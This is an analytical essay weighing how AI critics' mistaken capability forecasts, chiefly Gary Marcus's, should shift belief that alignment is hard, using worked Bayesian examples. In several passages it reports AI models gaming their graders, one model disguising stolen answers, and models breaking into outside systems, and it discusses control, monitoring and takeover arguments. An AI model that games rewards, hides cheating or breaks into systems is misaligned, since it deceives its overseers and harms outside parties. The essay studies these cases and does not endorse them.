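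- A learned system has a surprising success, such as proving a famous theorem. This had a 5 percent chance if the theory is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false.
- A familiar fault, such as making up facts, persists in the next model. This had a 95 percent chance if the theory is true and a 70 percent chance if it is false.

new odds = 1 × (0.05 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 0.17

probability of the theory = 0.17 / 1.17 ≈ 15%

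The success cuts the odds that the theory is true to an eighth of what they were. The fault's persistence raises them by only about a third, because most people who rejected the theory also expected the fault to persist.

Now suppose alignment is hard with a probability of 90 percent if the theory is true and 60 percent if it is false. The person's belief that alignment is hard changes as follows:

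before: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 75%

after: 0.145 × 0.90 + 0.855 × 0.60 ≈ 64%

The theory has lost most of its credibility, but the belief that alignment is hard has fallen by only 11 points. Changing one input at a time shows why:

| Change to the example | Belief in the theory afterward | Belief that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Falls from 75% to 64% |
| The success had a 20% chance if the theory is true | 40% | Falls from 75% to 72% |
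| The success had a 0.1% chance if the theory is true | 0.3% | Falls from 75% to 60% |
| Alignment is hard with a probability of 30% if the theory is false | 15% | Falls from 60% to 39% |

Even evidence that all but destroys the theory can't push the second belief below 60 percent, because that is the probability someone who had never believed the theory would give to alignment being hard. The drop is much larger in the last row because that person has few other reasons to worry. The drop always equals the loss of belief in the theory multiplied by the gap between the two conditional probabilities, so here it is 35.5 points × 0.3, or about 11 points.

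In practice, then, the main question for a reader is how worried about AI people are if they reject the critics' theory. Many are very worried. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus notes that he and Geoffrey Hinton are both "really, deeply worried about AI", although Hinton thinks neural networks understand the world and Marcus thinks they do not. Yudkowsky is also very worried, and he never doubted that a superintelligent machine would understand people.

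The second row of the table is closer to the numbers Marcus might choose. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that nobody could tell how far OpenAI's October results would generalize without knowing how the system worked or how often it failed. If the system relied heavily on a symbolic checker, its success is less surprising under the critics' theory and should count less against it. But the critics should have said before the results came out how surprising such a success would be, because someone who decides this afterward can protect almost any theory.

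The example also leaves out direct evidence about alignment. During training, o3 increasingly sided with its grader, which was a reason to expect trouble whatever one thinks about built-in structure.

### Errors that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the success and the fault are independent pieces of evidence, but many results in the critics' record aren't independent. If the person in the example saw three surprising successes and counted each at full strength, their belief in the theory would drop to about 0.3 percent. But if all three came from one advance, such as training models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, the second and third should change that belief very little, because after the first they were likely whether or not the theory was true.

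This probably describes much of what happened between 2024 and 2026. Improvements in block puzzles, ARC tasks and mathematics all followed the arrival of reasoning models. Counting each improvement as a separate failure for the critics is fair when measuring how often they were right, but it exaggerates the evidence against their theory. Marcus's correct predictions about GPT-4's invented facts, erratic errors and unreliable medical advice likewise aren't three independent confirmations, because those faults were closely related.

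A capability prediction and an alignment argument can also rest on the same assumption. Marcus doubted that networks could follow a story or conceive of harm. Both doubts came from a low estimate of what a network can learn from data, so evidence against one is evidence against the other. The argument from opacity doesn't depend on that estimate. A network that learns more sophisticated ideas may even be harder to inspect, because an inspector would have more to find.

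### Right for the wrong reason

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer on familiar examples for a reason that fails elsewhere. Critics can also make correct predictions for reasons that don't hold up. Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-4 would not reliably keep to human values, but he and Davis had given lack of understanding as the reason, and it turned out to explain much less of the misbehavior than they expected.

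Why models misbehave affects what to expect from more capable ones. Models that misbehave because they don't understand harm should behave better as they come to understand more, but if training rewards the misbehavior, a more capable model may become better at cheating. The late version of o3 and the Claude Mythos model that disguised its stolen answers both fit the second explanation.

Poor understanding can still count as one of several causes of misalignment. The Claude models that broke into outside systems had misjudged whether their surroundings were real, and better judgment might have stopped them. But the record no longer supports treating poor understanding as the main cause, or expecting that fixing it would solve the rest of the problem.

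Marcus also deserves credit for giving a practical warning. A company that took his 2022 list seriously would have monitored its models closely, kept them away from sensitive systems, and been better prepared for 2026. But the usefulness of that warning is not a reason to trust the next prediction based on the same explanation.

### Does underestimating AI make the danger larger?

A system with limited abilities can do only limited damage, even if its values are terrible, so the critics' low expectations of learned systems offered some reassurance. In a Fortune article (2024), Marcus dismissed the idea that AI was close to being powerful enough to kill everyone, writing, "Really, I assure you, it's not." If critics underestimated what AI could do, they may also have underestimated its risks.

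More invented numbers show how this could outweigh the drop in the earlier example. Suppose the probability of a serious failure falls from 75 to 64 percent, but the systems are capable enough that a failure would do twice as much damage. The expected damage rises by about 70 percent (0.64 × 2 / 0.75 ≈ 1.7). Someone who concludes from the critics' mistakes that AI is safer than they feared has considered the probability of failure but not the damage it would do.

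Capability can also reduce danger. A model that can infer what people mean is less likely to follow an instruction too literally. Some alignment researchers add that if ordinary preference training keeps working until models reach human ability, those models could help align their successors. That help would be very valuable, provided that the models' goal was to make the research succeed and not just to please whoever graded it.

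In his November post, Marcus calls "powerful" a vague word. He thinks the important questions are whether people can control the models and whether companies let them roam the internet. He has a point, since a mediocre agent with a company's passwords may do more harm than a brilliant one cut off from the outside world. But these questions can't be separated from capability for long, because companies give agents more access as a result of their becoming more useful, and breaking into a well-defended system takes skill. Marcus began his August interview by saying that these systems were clearly getting stronger.

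### What Marcus now says about loss of control

In September 2026, Marcus thought that AI companies were already failing to control their systems, but that this did not mean machines were about to wipe out humanity. He was responding to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, that the human species might not be here in five years. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) said Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do anytime soon, but called his account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible.

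A day later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he did not believe machines were trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He did not think they were superintelligent yet, though he presumed they eventually would be. He had also never seen anybody explain convincingly how even a superintelligent machine with a motive could kill everyone. He had responded similarly to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advising readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

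These doubts have little to do with the structure-first theory. Whether a hostile machine could kill every human depends on weapons, supply chains and how people would fight back, and a critic could be right about all of that while being wrong about neural networks. The doubts also apply only to extinction, and a machine could do enormous damage without killing everyone or seeking power.

Marcus also wrote that no safety research sponsored by "Doomers", his word for people who expect AI to cause human extinction, had produced a working solution to the core problem. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger and Marcus disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and what it would do, but they agree that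 no one can align it today.

Marcus became more insistent that autumn as reports of incidents accumulated. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relayed an Axios report covering OpenAI and other companies. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and he asked about the rest. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he said that companies should not be left to police themselves. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that AI would cost lives. In October, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compared the agents to cars with defective brakes.

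By November he was writing that generative AI had become more reckless and harder to monitor and control, and that his 2022 comparison of language models to a bull in a china shop had been true of every model since. The comparison is too sweeping, because current models differ widely in how often they cheat. His claim that the problem is getting worse is more plausible, though it mixes changes in the models with changes in how companies use them. Models produce far less toxic text than they did in 2021 and follow instructions better. But companies now let them act for long periods with less supervision, so a lapse that would once have produced an offensive paragraph can now lead to a break-in.

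### The other side's forecasts failed too

Marcus complains that journalists rarely hold optimists to their forecasts, and his favorite example is Elon Musk. Musk has missed many forecasts besides his date for AI smarter than any human. In 2019, according to Mitchell, he promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. More recently, Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots. Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a human.

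Musk's missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they are weak evidence for the critics' theory. Projects run late for many reasons, so he would probably have missed his deadlines whether or not intelligence needs built-in structure. In the terms of the worked example, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the odds barely change. The missed deadlines are more relevant to companies' safety claims, because executives who have repeatedly promised products too early may also say too early that they have their systems under control.

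Optimistic forecasts about symbolic AI have an equally poor record. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The expert systems of the 1980s, built from rules that human specialists helped write, proved brittle in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense they couldn't put into rules. Anyone who holds failed forecasts against neural networks should therefore also hold these against built-in structure.

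Some forecasts also look better than they once did. Mitchell's examples of confident predictions include a 2008 forecast by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That seemed rash in 2021. By the end of 2026 it looks too early but not absurd, and more accurate than the surveys of researchers she cites, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060.

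### Other people who argue from design

A good record on capabilities doesn't settle who is right about alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which they had pursued when most of their field had lost interest. Hinton and Bengio now warn that people could lose control of AI, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea that it threatens human survival.

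LeCun made his own architectural argument in talks from 2023. He supposed that each word a language model writes has some chance e of taking the answer off course. An answer of n words then stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. He concluded that such models could be neither reliable nor fully controllable. The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Without correction, an error rate of one line in a million would have given the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof about 3 chances in 100 million of being correct. LeCun also said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could soon answer correctly whether the object would move.

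LeCun instead proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest total cost. Designers fix some of the costs, including guardrails against harm, so that training cannot change them. This addresses a weakness of preference training, because the guardrails apply when the system chooses an action. But designers still have to decide what values the fixed costs should encode, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained which ones would make a machine kind. The design also includes a critic, which learns to predict future costs, and its predictions can drift away from what the designers intended.

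Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed in 2024, puts the structure outside the system. It has three parts:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

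The proposal allows the AI itself to be an opaque network. Unlike most arguments for structure, it becomes more practical as networks get better at reasoning. Agents that can formalize a research paper in 36 hours could also write many of the proofs that a verifier needs. The critics' failed predictions about mathematics therefore count in favor of one of the most symbol-heavy safety plans. The difficulty lies in the first two parts. As with Lean, somebody has to supply an exact statement to check, and a proof about a model of the world guarantees nothing where the model is wrong. The plan seems most promising for narrow systems, such as a controller that must keep a power grid within known limits.

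Byrnes reasons from the design of the brain. He argues that most of it, including the cortex, learns almost everything from experience, while a smaller part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. His nativism is therefore mostly about motives. If developers build AI on the same plan, he expects them to get its intelligence right before its drives, because researchers know much less about the circuits that make people care about one another. The result could be a very capable machine with no conscience. He worries less about systems that mainly imitate human writing, and o3's growing attention to its grader fits his view that learning from reward is riskier. But his argument concerns machines that nobody has built, so the record of language models barely tests it.

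Optimists infer the opposite from how developers train language models. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers can read and change every number in a network, which no parent or employer can do with a brain. That ability helps only if developers know which changes to make. Belrose and Pope also argued that human values fill the training text, so a model learns them early. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. GPT-4's sensible behavior supported them better than it supported Marcus and Davis, but the incidents of 2026 did not.

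Some pessimists respond that they always expected AI to appear well-behaved until it became capable enough to resist correction. On that view, good behavior in today's models is equally likely whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, so it should change nobody's mind. Optimists find this too convenient. They say that their own theory makes detailed predictions about current models, and that if those predictions succeed, it should gain credibility over a theory that predicts nothing until it is too late. It is also unclear which text best represents the pessimists' position. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single work states the AI safety community's case, and chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it comes closest.

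Both sides could make the dispute easier to settle by predicting a specific result in models that already exist. Højmark and colleagues' test of whether a model sides with the user or the grader is a suitable candidate. An optimist who infers safety from human text should expect models to side with users even after long training on rewards, while a pessimist should expect them to side with the grader more often as that training continues. In the one run of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined, the model sided with the grader.
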